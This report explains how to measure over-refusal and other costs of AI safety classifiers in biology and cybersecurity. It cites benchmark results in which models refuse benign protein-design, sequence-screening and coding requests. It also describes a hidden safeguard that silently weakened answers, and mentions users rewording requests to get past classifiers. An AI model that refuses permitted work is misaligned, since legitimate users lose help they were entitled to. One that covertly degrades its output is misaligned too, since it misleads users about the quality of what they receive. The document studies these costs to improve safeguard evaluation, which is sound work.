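Outsiders also need a way to confirm that nobody has changed the private part of the prompt set between rounds. Weidener and colleagues publish a hash, a short code computed from the text, for each of their 15 withheld prompts. Anyone who later obtains a prompt through approved channels can recompute its hash, which will differ from the published one if even one character has changed.

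### The risk of publishing

A single benign prompt usually gives an attacker nothing, but a large set that lists the result for each prompt shows which wordings the safeguard allows. An attacker could use that information to disguise a harmful request. Twin sets pose a more obvious problem because one prompt in each pair is harmful.

Developers of these sets differ in how much they publish. Knight and colleagues released 500 pairs containing only unclassified information. Wintermute and colleagues published two example tasks and restrict access to the full set of 107. Marshall and colleagues consider access requests from organisations with a record in AI safety research, and withhold the name of one dangerous theme on which most models answered freely.

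A reasonable compromise is to publish the easier levels of a near-domain benign set in full and share the harder ones only with vetted testers. The number of prompts flagged at each level can still be public, since it doesn't reveal which prompts got through.

### Weighting the results back to real use

A test set rarely has the same mix of difficulty levels as real requests. To estimate the rate for a particular group of users, the tester can weight the rate at each difficulty level by that level's share of the group's requests and add the results, just as the estimate for all traffic weights the rate for each group.

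Here are the estimates for three groups, using the classifier from the earlier example and invented shares of each group's biology requests.

| Group | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Estimated flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology students | 80% | 18% | 2% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Hospital laboratory staff | 50% | 40% | 9% | 1% | 2.3% |
| Virologists | 20% | 40% | 30% | 10% | 8.9% |

With 100 test prompts at each level, the margin of error for the virologists is about 2.3 points. That margin accounts for the limited number of prompts, but not for errors in each level's share of requests. If levels 1 and 4 each made up 15% of the virologists' requests, the estimate would rise to 11.3%.

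The best source for the shares is a sample of the group's real requests, which experts sort into the same levels as the test prompts. Developers can draw that sample from their logs. Outsiders can ask volunteers to record their requests for a few weeks, including any they held back because they expected a block. If neither is possible, experts can estimate the shares, but the tester should then show how much the result changes under different estimates.

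Weighting can't correct for test prompts that are harder than real requests at the same level. A developer can check for this by comparing the weighted estimate with the rate measured in the same group's traffic. If the estimate for virologists is 9% and the measured rate is 4%, the test prompts may be too hard, or the virologists may have learned what not to ask. A shadow deployment can help distinguish between these explanations, because the new safeguard hasn't yet blocked anyone. If the rate there is also about 4%, the prompts are probably too hard.

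## What tests on near-domain prompts have found

Near-domain prompts can contain raw data instead of questions. In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) tested whether a language model can screen biological designs for danger. They sent three Claude models the amino acid sequences of 482 toxins and 362 harmless proteins, written as strings of letters, and asked for a verdict of allow, flag or refuse on each. Two of the models often declined to give any verdict, so the test also measured how often they turned away harmless proteins.

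| Model | Toxins it declined to assess | Harmless proteins it declined to assess |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% (73.8–88.3%) | 37.6% (32.7–42.6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.3% (63.7–84.6%) | 6.6% (4.2–9.4%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals. Related proteins tend to get the same response, so Ali and colleagues sorted the sequences into 444 clusters by similarity and resampled whole clusters. This made Sonnet 5's interval for toxins about twice as wide as it would be for 482 independent sequences, but barely changed its interval for harmless proteins. Of the same 362 harmless proteins, Sonnet 5 declined 136 and Opus 4.8 declined 24, a difference far too large to be chance.

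Every sequence came with the same instructions, so differences between the sequences must explain Opus 4.8's gap between toxins and harmless proteins. The instructions, which describe the task as screening, could partly explain Sonnet 5's higher rate on harmless proteins.

Refusal rates may also change over time. In a separate run on 200 of the same sequences, Opus 4.8 declined 18 of 100 harmless proteins, compared with 24 of 362 in the full run. Either those 100 proteins were unusually likely to cause a refusal, or something changed between the runs. Sonnet 5 declined about 37% of harmless proteins in both runs, but it declined 57% of toxins in the smaller run and 83% in the full one. Ali and colleagues note that a developer can change a hosted model, and that identical requests don't always get identical responses.

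The same paper shows how much the uncertainty in a refusal rate can depend on which test cases are counted as independent. Its rule-based screen, which checks gene-editing plans without a language model, refused none of 288 legitimate plans. If the plans are independent, the true refusal rate is probably no higher than 1.03%. But 280 of them differ only in the name of one gene, and all 288 come from three templates. If each template counts as one independent case, the upper limit is 63%.

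### Leaving refusals out or counting them as flags

Ali and colleagues scored the 844 sequences in two ways. One excluded the sequences the model declined to assess, and the other counted each refusal as a warning that the protein is dangerous.

| Model | Toxins flagged, refusals left out | Harmless flagged, refusals left out | Toxins flagged, refusals counted | Harmless flagged, refusals counted |
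|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2.4% | 0% | 83.2% | 37.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 28.1% | 1.5% | 83.0% | 8.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 0.3% |

Sonnet 5 cleared all 226 harmless proteins that it assessed, but it refused to assess another 136. Its score is perfect only if those refusals are excluded. To measure how safeguards affect legitimate users, a tester should therefore keep every benign request in the denominator and count each refusal as a failure.

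Neither leaving refusals out nor counting them as detections is a good way to measure skill at detecting toxins. Leaving them out discards cases where the system may have recognised a danger, while counting them gives credit to a model that declines anything that looks like biology. Ali and colleagues describe a refusal as a policy response correlated with hazard, which is weaker evidence than a judgement about a particular protein.

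A low refusal rate alone doesn't show that a safeguard is good. Haiku 4.5, for example, allowed all 482 toxins, often because it mistook them for defensins, immune proteins with a similar folded shape. Its only warning was about a harmless protein whose sequence contained two valid letter codes that the model mistook for errors.

### Whether the classifier or the model refused

The protein test can't distinguish classifier blocks from trained refusals because its software searched responses for phrases such as "I can't help" and didn't check for the machine-readable label that Anthropic attaches to a classifier refusal. In an earlier run, Ali and colleagues recorded that the provider's usage-policy filter had blocked their requests to Opus 4.8. A filter could plausibly have caused the later refusals too, but the earlier blocks don't prove it.

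Wintermute and colleagues separated filter blocks from refusals by the agent itself in BioSecBench-Refusal, their test of AI agents on biology tasks. They identified filter blocks by the distinctive notice or label that each provider returns, then had a judging model check the remaining runs for refusals by the agent. They tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, and gave each combination three attempts at every task. Refusal rates on the 61 routine tasks ranged from 7% to 74%, with Anthropic's Opus models refusing most.

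Filters accounted for most refusals in the majority of combinations. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of attempts and the model declined another 4%, or about 7% of the attempts that reached it. The filter added refusals on at most 40% of attempts, because the model might have declined some of the blocked ones anyway. The testers couldn't switch the filter off to check.

Wintermute and colleagues also asked the models to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. For GPT-5.5, the filter still blocked 40% of all tasks, but the share refused by the model itself rose from 4% to 20%. Asking a model to look for danger seems to make it more cautious, even about published research. If so, the protein-screening test may overstate how often the same models would refuse a biologist who wanted help with a sequence.

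Nearly all of the 16 combinations refused more of the routine tasks than of the 46 dangerous ones. The test design explains much of this difference. The testers hid the danger in attached files and avoided alarming words in the dangerous requests, while many routine requests mentioned pathogens or toxins. Combinations that refused more of the routine tasks also tended to refuse more of the dangerous ones (correlation 0.91). Both results suggest that the filters react mainly to the wording of a request, but they don't show how well the filters would detect an openly dangerous one.

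### Protein design on harmless targets

The benign prompts in RefusalBench concern human proteins with no biosecurity annotation, so a refusal counts as a loss even on the narrow account. Weidener and colleagues sent 47 of these prompts to 19 models in May 2026, five times each. Overall, the models refused 20% of attempts, but individual rates ranged from 0% to 91.5%. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 had the highest rate, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 76.6% and GPT-5.5 at 57.9%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 3.8% and xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 3.0%.

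The published intervals treat the 235 attempts per model as independent, which puts Opus 4.7's refusal rate between 70.8% and 81.6%. Treating only the 47 prompts as independent widens that range to 63–86%, which is still well above the 22–48% range for Opus 4.6, which refused 33.3% of attempts.

A prompt-by-prompt comparison shows that Opus 4.7 usually refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 usually answered, and no prompts changed in the other direction. Of the 23, 21 were benign and two were borderline. Both versions refused every dual-use prompt, so the change brought no visible gain on those prompts. It may have made the system harder to jailbreak, which RefusalBench doesn't measure.

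The rates also varied by task. Here are the results on benign prompts for the four Claude models together:

| Task on a harmless human protein | Share of attempts refused |
|---|---|
| Predict its structure | 10.1% |
| Write a laboratory protocol | 25.0% |
| Write analysis code | 27.0% |
| Design a protein that binds to it | 33.9% |
| Design a new protein | 39.2% |
| Design a sequence | 48.3% |
| Design an enzyme | 83.6% |
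| Improve stability | 100% |

Weidener and colleagues ranked the tasks in advance by how directly someone could act on the answer, and refusals broadly followed that ranking. They take this as a sign that Anthropic's policy responds to the directness of possible harm as well as to keywords, though they concede they can't rule out a keyword effect without rewording the prompts. The figure for stability comes from only three prompts, so it is weak evidence about stability work in general.

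The Claude models refused more than a quarter of the benign analysis-code prompts, which serve as RefusalBench's control. GPT-5.5 refused 97% of coding prompts across all three risk levels. It must therefore have refused at least about 91% of the benign ones, even if it refused every borderline and dual-use prompt. A programmer who works with protein data could lose as much help as a virologist does, without asking for anything the safeguard is meant to stop.

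Counting only refusals misses incomplete help. On the benign prompts, another 18% of responses omitted substantial parts of the answer or addressed an altered version of the task. RefusalBench also defines a refusal slightly differently in its methods and results sections, but this has little effect because the two categories involved each make up only about 1% of responses.

There is some evidence that Anthropic's refusals came from a filter. Of the 2,223 refusals by Claude models, 2,218 were recorded as due to a safety policy. The benchmark's rules automatically assign that reason to some filtered responses, which may explain part of the uniformity. In a smaller test with 36 prompts, the researchers varied the standing instructions sent with every request. The Claude models refused every borderline and dual-use prompt under all of the instructions, as a filter outside the model might. But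 Sonnet 4.6 refused between 42% and 62% of benign prompts depending on the instructions, so the instructions still affected legitimate users.

### Separating benign prompts from dangerous ones

Weidener and colleagues combine the two kinds of error in Youden's J,

J = share of dangerous prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused.

A model that refuses only dangerous prompts scores 1, and one that refuses dangerous and benign prompts equally often scores 0. When the dual-use prompts are treated as the dangerous group, Grok 4.20 scores 0.787, Opus 4.6 scores 0.667 and Opus 4.7 scores 0.234. Kimi K2.6 refuses 95.3% of dual-use prompts but scores only 0.038, because it refuses nearly as many benign ones.

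These scores are higher when a model refuses dual-use work, although such refusals are often a loss under the broad account. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scores 0.132 because it refuses only 17% of the dual-use prompts. Its score rose to 0.922 when the researchers replaced those prompts with the 15 that any careful model should refuse. A verified researcher who studies toxins would probably prefer Gemini's behaviour, even though its J is lower than Opus 4.7's on the dual-use prompts. Testers should therefore publish both refusal rates beside J and state which prompts they counted as dangerous.

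Neither version of J measures resistance to attack. A model can refuse 15 openly harmful prompts and still answer the same requests in disguise.

### Milder results on general biology

Marshall and colleagues found much less over-refusal with BioTIER. Most of the 52 frontier models they tested answered the large majority of the benign biology prompts. The researchers also concluded that a model can refuse more high-risk requests without becoming more restrictive about biology as a whole.

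This is consistent with the higher refusal rates in the other tests. Many of BioTIER's benign prompts ask for general or widely known facts, while RefusalBench asks for protein designs and BioSecBench-Refusal asks agents to carry out research tasks. The same model could answer a student who wants an explanation and refuse an engineer who wants a working design. Marshall and colleagues' finding is also only about most models, so a few may still refuse a great deal. Since developers tend to put their strictest safeguards on their most capable models, those few may include the ones a professional scientist would choose.

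### Requests from network defenders

An average can also hide differences between kinds of cybersecurity work. Under the main limit that Saebo and colleagues set, GPT-6 Astra's wrongful refusal rate was 27.6%, but it refused about 1% of requests to explain a flaw and all 157 of the allowed requests for a proof of concept. The safeguard would therefore barely affect defenders who want to understand flaws, but it would stop Astra from helping those who have to demonstrate them.

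Explaining a request's purpose may not help either, since Campbell and colleagues saw fewer refusals after removing such explanations from student defenders' requests.

### When equal averages hide unequal rates

Comparing different models can't isolate how their classifiers treat scientists, because the models' trained refusals also differ. Cunningham and colleagues instead set their linear probe and the external classifiers to the same average refusal rate on WildChat. The probe still flagged benign scientific requests at a higher rate, which is direct evidence that safeguards with the same average refusal rate can block legitimate requests near the restricted domain at different rates. However, the probe let through only about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 exchanges from people paid to attack the system.

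The production system uses the probe to decide which exchanges need a closer look, and then combines its raw score with that of an external classifier:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

A mistake by the probe can therefore persist after the second check. Suppose a harmless chemistry question scores 2 on the probe and −2 on the external classifier, and the system blocks anything above zero. The final score is 0.2, so the system blocks the question even though the classifier alone would have allowed it. Combining the scores can also prevent mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attacks, the probe's scores were less closely correlated with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores were with each other. If the same holds for benign questions, one score will often offset an error in the other.

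The production system's refusal rate on all traffic is 0.014 percentage points higher than the earlier cascade's, which had no probe. The probe may not be the cause, since the two systems served different traffic. But if the extra refusals fell entirely on a group of scientists who send 0.5% of queries, that group's refusal rate would rise by 2.8 points, so a change too small to matter in the average could be obvious to them.

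### Which comparisons are valid

The table lists results on benign or legitimate prompts. Its intervals for RefusalBench and BioSecBench-Refusal treat each prompt or task as one independent result, even if testers ran it more than once.

| Test | Prompts | Model | Refused | All-traffic rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | 362 harmless proteins to screen | Sonnet 5 | 37.6% (33–43%) | – |
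| | | Opus 4.8 | 6.6% (4–9%) | – |
| Weidener and colleagues | 47 benign protein-design prompts | Opus 4.7 | 76.6% (63–86%) | – |
| | | GPT-5.5 | 57.9% (44–71%) | – |
| | | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% (1–14%) | – |
| Wintermute and colleagues | 61 routine research tasks | GPT-5.5 | 44% (32–56%) | – |
| Saebo and colleagues | 587 cyber requests | GPT-6 Astra | 27.6% (24–31%) | – |
| seconds0 | 15 high-school biology questions | Fable 5 | 100% (80–100%) | Under 5% of sessions |

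Models in the same test faced the same prompts, so readers can compare them directly. Comparisons between tests are much weaker. Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of prompts requesting protein designs, and Opus 4.8 refused 6.6% of prompts requesting a verdict on a sequence, so the drop could come entirely from the change of task. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of prompts in one test and 44% in another. The intervals overlap, and the tests use different prompts and definitions of a refusal, so the gap is no evidence that its safeguards changed.

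The tests also differ in what a perfect score would be. A model with sensible rules should answer every benign protein-design prompt, but Wintermute and colleagues say that refusing some of their routine tasks may be reasonable. The 44% therefore measures how strict the system is, and perhaps only some of those refusals are errors.

The last column needs the most careful reading because near-domain prompts and ordinary traffic are different populations. The figures in Fable 5's row are compatible because most sessions don't involve biology. The 0.05% from Anthropic's shadow deployment is for Sonnet 4.5, which none of these tests included. If Sonnet 5's safeguards also refused 0.05% of all queries, and the 37.6% came entirely from those safeguards, the two rates would be compatible as long as requests like the protein-screening ones made up no more than about one query in 750.

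## Weighing what a block costs the person blocked

A refusal rate doesn't show how much work a blocked user lost. To turn a count of blocks into a loss, a tester has to find out what happened after each block and put a value on it. The expected loss per user over a month is then

L = f₁l₁ + f₂l₂ + … + fₘlₘ,

where f₁ is how often the first outcome happens to an average user in that month, l₁ is the average loss each time, and so on for the other outcomes. The loss can be in minutes, money or failed tasks, as long as every term has the same unit. Each block belongs to one outcome only. If a user rewords a question twice and then settles for a weaker model's answer, the tester records one fallback and adds the minutes spent rewording.

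Here is an invented month for 100 researchers:

| Outcome | Times it happens | Minutes lost each time | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording gets an answer | 300 | 2 | 600 |
| A fallback model answers | 200 | 5 | 1,000 |
| An agent stops midway through a task | 20 | 90 | 1,800 |
| The developer restricts an account | 0.1 | 2,400 | 240 |
| A researcher stops asking | 4 | 600 | 2,400 |

The researchers lost 6,040 minutes in total, or about an hour per researcher. Rewording accounts for 58% of the 520 blocks in the first three rows but only 10% of the lost time. The four researchers who stopped asking account for 40% of that time, but a count of blocks would leave them out.

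### Putting a value on each outcome

When a blocked user rewords a request, the developer can estimate the loss from its logs as the time between the block and the next answer on the same subject. This estimate leaves out any drop in the answer's usefulness. A vaccine researcher who removes the pathogen's name to get past the classifier may receive general advice that doesn't apply to that pathogen.

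When an agent stops midway, the loss depends mostly on whether it has saved its work. If a three-hour run is equally likely to stop at any point and nothing is saved, the user loses 90 minutes on average. The loss is larger if the user started the run in the evening and finds in the morning that it stopped after ten minutes. Some jobs, such as moving a laboratory's records to a new database, are also worse half-finished than never begun.

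An account restriction can stop all of a person's work with the model, including work unrelated to the restricted field. Restrictions are so rare that a survey of 100 researchers would usually find none, so a tester needs the developer's full record of them, including those it reversed on appeal.

For people who stop asking, the tester can estimate the time lost by multiplying the drop in the number of questions they ask by the time each answer used to save. A researcher who used to ask 40 biology questions a month, and saved 15 minutes on each, loses 600 minutes a month. If the researcher takes the questions to another company's model, the loss is only the difference in time saved between the two models.

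### The quality gap after a fallback

Anthropic offers the same underlying model with two levels of safeguards, which allows a direct estimate of the stricter level's effect on performance. Anthropic's September 2026 announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, includes results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that an agent carries out through a computer's command line. Claude Mythos 5.1, the version for vetted users, scored 60.9%, while Claude Fable 5.1, the public version, scored 55.8%.

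Write a for the share of attempts in which Fable's safeguards intervened, and d for the average fall in the success rate on those attempts. On all other attempts the two versions are the same model and should do equally well, so

gap = a × d.

The success rate can't fall by more than 100 percentage points, so d is at most 1 and a is at least as large as the gap. If the 5.1-point gap is real, the safeguards affected at least about 5% of attempts.

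The gap could partly be noise. According to Anthropic's technical report on the two models, the benchmark has 66 tasks, which Mythos 5.1 attempted ten times each and Fable 5.1 fifteen times. The reported standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points match the usual formula if every attempt is independent. On that assumption, the 95% interval for the gap is about 0.3 to 9.9 points, which barely excludes zero. Repeated attempts at the same task tend to end the same way, so the gap on these 66 tasks is probably more certain than the interval suggests, but it is a less reliable guide to other tasks. A gap of 5.1 points is equivalent to losing between three and four tasks completely, and a different set of 66 might easily contain one such task or eight.

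The true share of affected attempts is probably well above 5%, because a fallback model often succeeds. On an earlier test, Terminal-Bench 2.1, Anthropic reported scores of 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5, with 20.9% of Fable's attempts falling back to Claude Opus 4.8. The safeguards therefore affected almost six times as many attempts as the 3.7% minimum a reader could have inferred from the scores alone.

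Dividing 3.7 by 20.9% gives an average fall of about 18 points on the affected attempts. If a user loses half an hour to a failed task, each fallback loses them about five minutes on average, the figure in the invented table. But Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% on the whole benchmark, only 5.3 points below Mythos 5. The larger fall on the affected attempts may mean that the safeguards intervened mainly on tasks where the older model is unusually weak, or that changing models partway through did some harm of its own. The 3.7-point gap could also be due to chance, because its interval includes zero if Fable 5 had the same 445 attempts as the other two models.

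### How blocked tasks are scored

The size of the gap also depends on how the tester handles blocked tasks. In the September tests, Anthropic scored blocked tasks as zero for both Fable models on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and for Fable 5 on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. On the other benchmarks, Opus 4.8 completed the blocked cybersecurity tasks and Opus 5 completed the biology ones.

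Suppose a model without safeguards solves 60 of 100 tasks. The safeguards block ten tasks, six of which the model would have solved. A fallback model can solve four of the ten. The guarded model scores 54% if blocked tasks count as zero and 58% if the fallback model attempts them, so the same blocks lower the score by either six points or two. The first score fits a developer who hasn't switched fallbacks on, and the second fits someone using Anthropic's own applications. A tester should publish both scores and the number of blocked tasks.

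Benchmark scores may be missing for the tasks that safeguards affect most. Anthropic gave no separate score for Fable 5 on ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program from its compiled form, because the cyber classifiers block that kind of work. If every task falls back to Opus 4.8, the score with safeguards is the Opus 4.8 score. Depending on how many sessions the agent had, Opus 4.8 scored 79% to 88% and Mythos 5 scored 84% to 93%. The safeguards would then lower the score by only about five points, even though they affect every task.

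The most recent figures have a similar omission. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page, gives cybersecurity and protein design scores for Mythos 5.2 but none for the public Fable 5.2. On a set of scientific research tasks, it lists Fable 5.2 at 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 at 75.3%, and it attributes such differences to safeguards. The 0.7-point gap is far too small to interpret, since scores for the previous generation on the same benchmark had standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points.

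Even a complete set of scores would soon go out of date. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, points out that Anthropic can retune its classifiers at any time, and proposes that evaluators report how much of a model's capability its users receive. Such a report needs to include the test date as well as the model's name.

### One question about saponin

A benchmark gap measures the difference between the chosen model and the developer's fallback, but users can also switch to other models. In September 2026, the researcher Bede Constantinides and his colleague Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist, gave several models the same prompt about saponin, a soap-like plant compound. Laboratories use it to burst human cells in a patient's sample, so that an enzyme can destroy the human DNA and leave the microbes' DNA for sequencing. The prompt asked each model to research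 how saponin acts on mammalian cell membranes and why the method works best in very salty conditions.

Constantinides and Quick (2026) report in *Asking open models about molecular biology* that Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 answered, as did four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The table gives the highest-graded run for each model.

| Model | Grade | Cost | Time |
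|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 85% | $0.99 | 27 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85% | $0.05 | 3.5 minutes |
| GLM-5.3 | 75% | $0.36 | 4.6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75% | $2.15 | 7.4 minutes |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 70% | $0.07 | 14 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Refused | $0.02 | – |

One prompt can show that a legitimate question was blocked and that good substitutes existed for it, but not how often Opus 5.5 refuses biologists. Constantinides and Quick describe earlier Opus safeguards as erratic. In one week, Opus refused to explain what a *k*-mer is (a short stretch of DNA sequence) but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. A second attempt at the saponin question might therefore have succeeded.

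The grades are just as tentative. Quick wrote the question and graded the answers, and he gave DeepSeek's model only 60% for a run at a lower effort setting. The two Claude models ran at high effort, while three of the four open models had their best run at maximum effort. Constantinides and Quick present the result as a single example.

It is still enough to show why the same refusal can have very different costs. If V is the value of an answer to the user, the loss from a block is

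l = V(blocked model) − V(next-best option) + cost of switching.

For someone who already has an account with a service that offers DeepSeek's model, switching takes a few minutes and costs five cents. The difference in value between the two models' answers is unknown, because Opus 5.5 never produced one for Quick to grade, but it can't be large if an 85% report was good enough. A hospital researcher whose employer permits only Claude may be able to use Opus 5. A researcher who can use neither DeepSeek's model nor Opus 5 must read the papers, which could take a day.

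Testers should therefore ask blocked users what they did next and which other tools they were allowed to use. The answers will go out of date as other models improve. Easy substitutes also reduce the protection a block provides, since someone with harmful intent can switch models too. This hardly matters for the saponin question, but for a dual-use request the developer should count easy substitutes as reducing both the block's burden on legitimate users and its protection against misuse.

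### Blocks the user can't see

Users can switch to the next-best option only if they notice that the first one has failed. At first, users got no notice when Fable 5's safeguard against building competing frontier models weakened an answer. Anthropic had disclosed in the model's technical report that this safeguard, unlike those for biology and cybersecurity, would "not be visible to the user". After an outcry in June 2026, the company reversed the policy within days. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes its apology for making "the wrong tradeoff". Users now see a fallback, and software developers receive a reason.

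Anthropic argued that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it until they find a way around it, so it has to be robust. The company could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and ship it quickly with very few false positives. In the loss formula, hiding the safeguard therefore makes f smaller, but it probably also makes l larger. An engineer who receives a refusal can switch models at once, while one who receives a subtly worse answer may spend days looking for a mistake in their own code, or build on the answer without realising anything is wrong. Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in the model, which would look like ordinary errors to a user.

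Outsiders can measure neither f nor l for a hidden safeguard. Anyone can record a visible block, but to detect hidden weakening, a tester has to compare the model's success rates with and without the safeguard on tasks with known answers. If the safeguard lowers the success rate from 60% to 50%, the tester needs about 385 attempts with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Few people outside the company could obtain the version without the safeguard. The developer can count its own interventions, but users would have to trust its figures.

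### Whom approved access relieves

Developers also try to reduce the loss by loosening safeguards for vetted people. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program used to have one level of access, which covered only the Opus models and Sonnet 5, so approved professionals met fewer blocks but still could not use the company's most capable model. In October 2026 Anthropic added its Mythos models to the program and split it into three tiers.

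| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Testing power grids, flight systems and other critical infrastructure | Organisations, up to 25 users | None |

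The first tier should help many defenders, including volunteers who maintain open-source software. But an independent consultant whom a bank hires to attack its network can't get permission for that work as an individual. A firm can qualify for the Red Team tier with one piece of evidence, such as recent credit for finding a flaw listed in the public CVE catalogue. Otherwise, it needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, and evidence of recent work. Work for clients requires a further approval, which takes about a week. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for security products whose customers can prompt the model themselves, and people on its free plan can't join.

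Applicants also face burdens that are hard to measure in minutes. Individuals must show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic says that the identity company Persona holds these images, and that Anthropic can view them but doesn't copy them. Participants must generally let Anthropic retain their data. A firm that wants Red Team access must also attest that it runs background checks and controls its employees' devices. A large bank probably does both already, but a small firm might have to buy equipment and change its procedures. A tester should list these requirements separately and ask people who decided not to apply which one was the reason.

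Anthropic warns approved participants that its classifiers may still block work that their tier allows. In an email that Fintable (2026) published, its safeguards team invites them to report such cases through a form. Administrative mistakes can affect more users. If an organisation on the developer platform exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all its workspaces lose their special access until it is back within the limit.

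Biologists waited longer for access. When Fable 5 launched in June, Anthropic planned to open a programme for biology researchers "in the coming weeks", according to the business technology website i-SCOOP. The first participants in the Life Sciences Verification Program had enrolled by 1 September, twelve weeks after the launch. At that time, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations and had not yet opened enrolment to scientists generally, but life scientists can now apply.

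Those months count toward the user's wait even though no application was pending. The wait that matters to a user runs from the first block to the first successful use of the looser model, excluding any period when nobody could use that model. A published target for reviewing applications covers only part of this wait. On some cloud services, for example, access to Mythos begins about five business days after approval.

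OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber, but there is little evidence about how it treats applicants. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher describes applying as an individual. The identity check succeeded, but the site still reported that it couldn't verify the researcher or that the account was ineligible. Support staff said they had no way to escalate the case. The same person had joined Anthropic's programme immediately. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but it is a reason for testers to count failed applications as well as approvals. Applicants can't tell what to correct if the message doesn't distinguish a technical fault from a decision.

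### Counting what a programme saves

To judge how much a programme helps, an evaluator should start with everyone whose legitimate work the safeguard blocks, including those who never apply. Suppose 100 penetration testers each lose six hours a month to blocks. Without a programme, they lose 3,600 hours over six months. Now suppose 70 apply, each spending four hours on the paperwork, and the developer approves 50 after a month. Each approved tester then loses one hour a month to blocks.

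| Source of loss over six months | Hours |
|---|---|
| 30 testers who never apply | 1,080 |
| 20 whom the developer turns down | 720 |
| 50 approved testers, while they wait | 300 |
| 50 approved testers, after approval | 250 |
| Paperwork for 70 applications | 280 |
| Total | 2,630 |

The programme admits half the testers and cuts each one's monthly loss from six hours to one after approval, but it saves only 970 hours, or 27% of the original loss. Halving the wait would save another 125 hours, because each approved tester would get that reduction half a month sooner. Admitting the 20 rejected applicants on the same terms would save 500 hours, if their work is as legitimate as the example assumes.

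## Measuring the extra compute and delay

Only a few people lose work to blocks, but the classifiers read everyone's requests, and all users share the cost of running them. Inference overhead expresses that cost as a percentage:

overhead = cost of running the classifiers / cost of running the model alone.

Suppose a model answers a million requests a day at 6.7 cents each, and its safeguard has an overhead of 23.7%. Each request then costs about 1.6 cents more, which few users would notice, but the total is nearly $16,000 a day. If the safeguard also blocks 500 requests, the people who sent them may each lose an hour, while the refusals don't affect anyone else. A 1% overhead and a 1% refusal rate are therefore very different losses, so it makes no sense to add the two percentages.

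### Rebuilding the 23.7%

Sharma and colleagues calculated the 23.7% from token counts and prices. They sampled 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs from Claude.ai traffic and found an average of 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. Their input classifier reads the input and writes one token, and their output classifier reads the output and writes none. They built both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the one being guarded, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and used each model's price per token as its cost.

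Anthropic's *Pricing*, a slightly later price list, lists Sonnet at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, and Haiku at $0.80 and $4.

| | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost in cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | 19,323 | 607 | 6.708 |
| Input classifier | 19,323 | 1 | 1.546 |
| Output classifier | 607 | 0 | 0.049 |

The classifiers cost 1.595 cents, or 23.8% of the model's 6.708. The extra tenth of a point is probably rounding.

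The input classifier accounts for 97% of the extra compute because the average prompt is 32 times as long as the answer. All users share the expense, but those with long documents add more to it. Answering a 100-token question in 2,000 tokens would take only about 5.6% more compute, while summarizing a long report in one line would take nearly 27% more.

Classifier size matters just as much. The early prototype guarded Sonnet with classifiers built from Sonnet, which by the same arithmetic gives an overhead of about 89%. If Sonnet had instead classified from written instructions and reasoned before each verdict, it would have written about 480 extra tokens per request and doubled the cost of each request.

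The method depends on several simplifications. Prices include a profit margin, so they reflect relative compute only if the margin is similar for both models. Sharma and colleagues also assumed that the classifiers read each output once, after it was complete, although the real output classifier works while the model is writing. They further assumed that the system caches the fixed instructions around each prompt, so it doesn't process them again.

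Caching can change the overhead a lot. On Anthropic's price list, reading a token from the cache costs a tenth of the normal price. Suppose 90% of each prompt is earlier conversation that the guarded model reads from its cache. The overhead is about 17% if the input classifier can also read that part from a cache, but 79% if it has to process the whole conversation again at full price.

### What a cascade costs

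Because a cascade runs its costlier second stage only on suspicious requests, the average cost per request is

c = c₁ + e × c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running each stage on one request and e is the share of requests that the first stage escalates. The first stage can afford to escalate many harmless requests because, as Anthropic points out, the user doesn't get a refusal unless the second stage agrees.

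In the two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the first stage costs about a third as much as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic. With c₂ set to 1,

c = 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433.

The first stage accounts for 0.333 of that, or 77%, matching the paper's figure. Halving the first stage's compute would therefore save 38%, while halving the share escalated would save only 12%.

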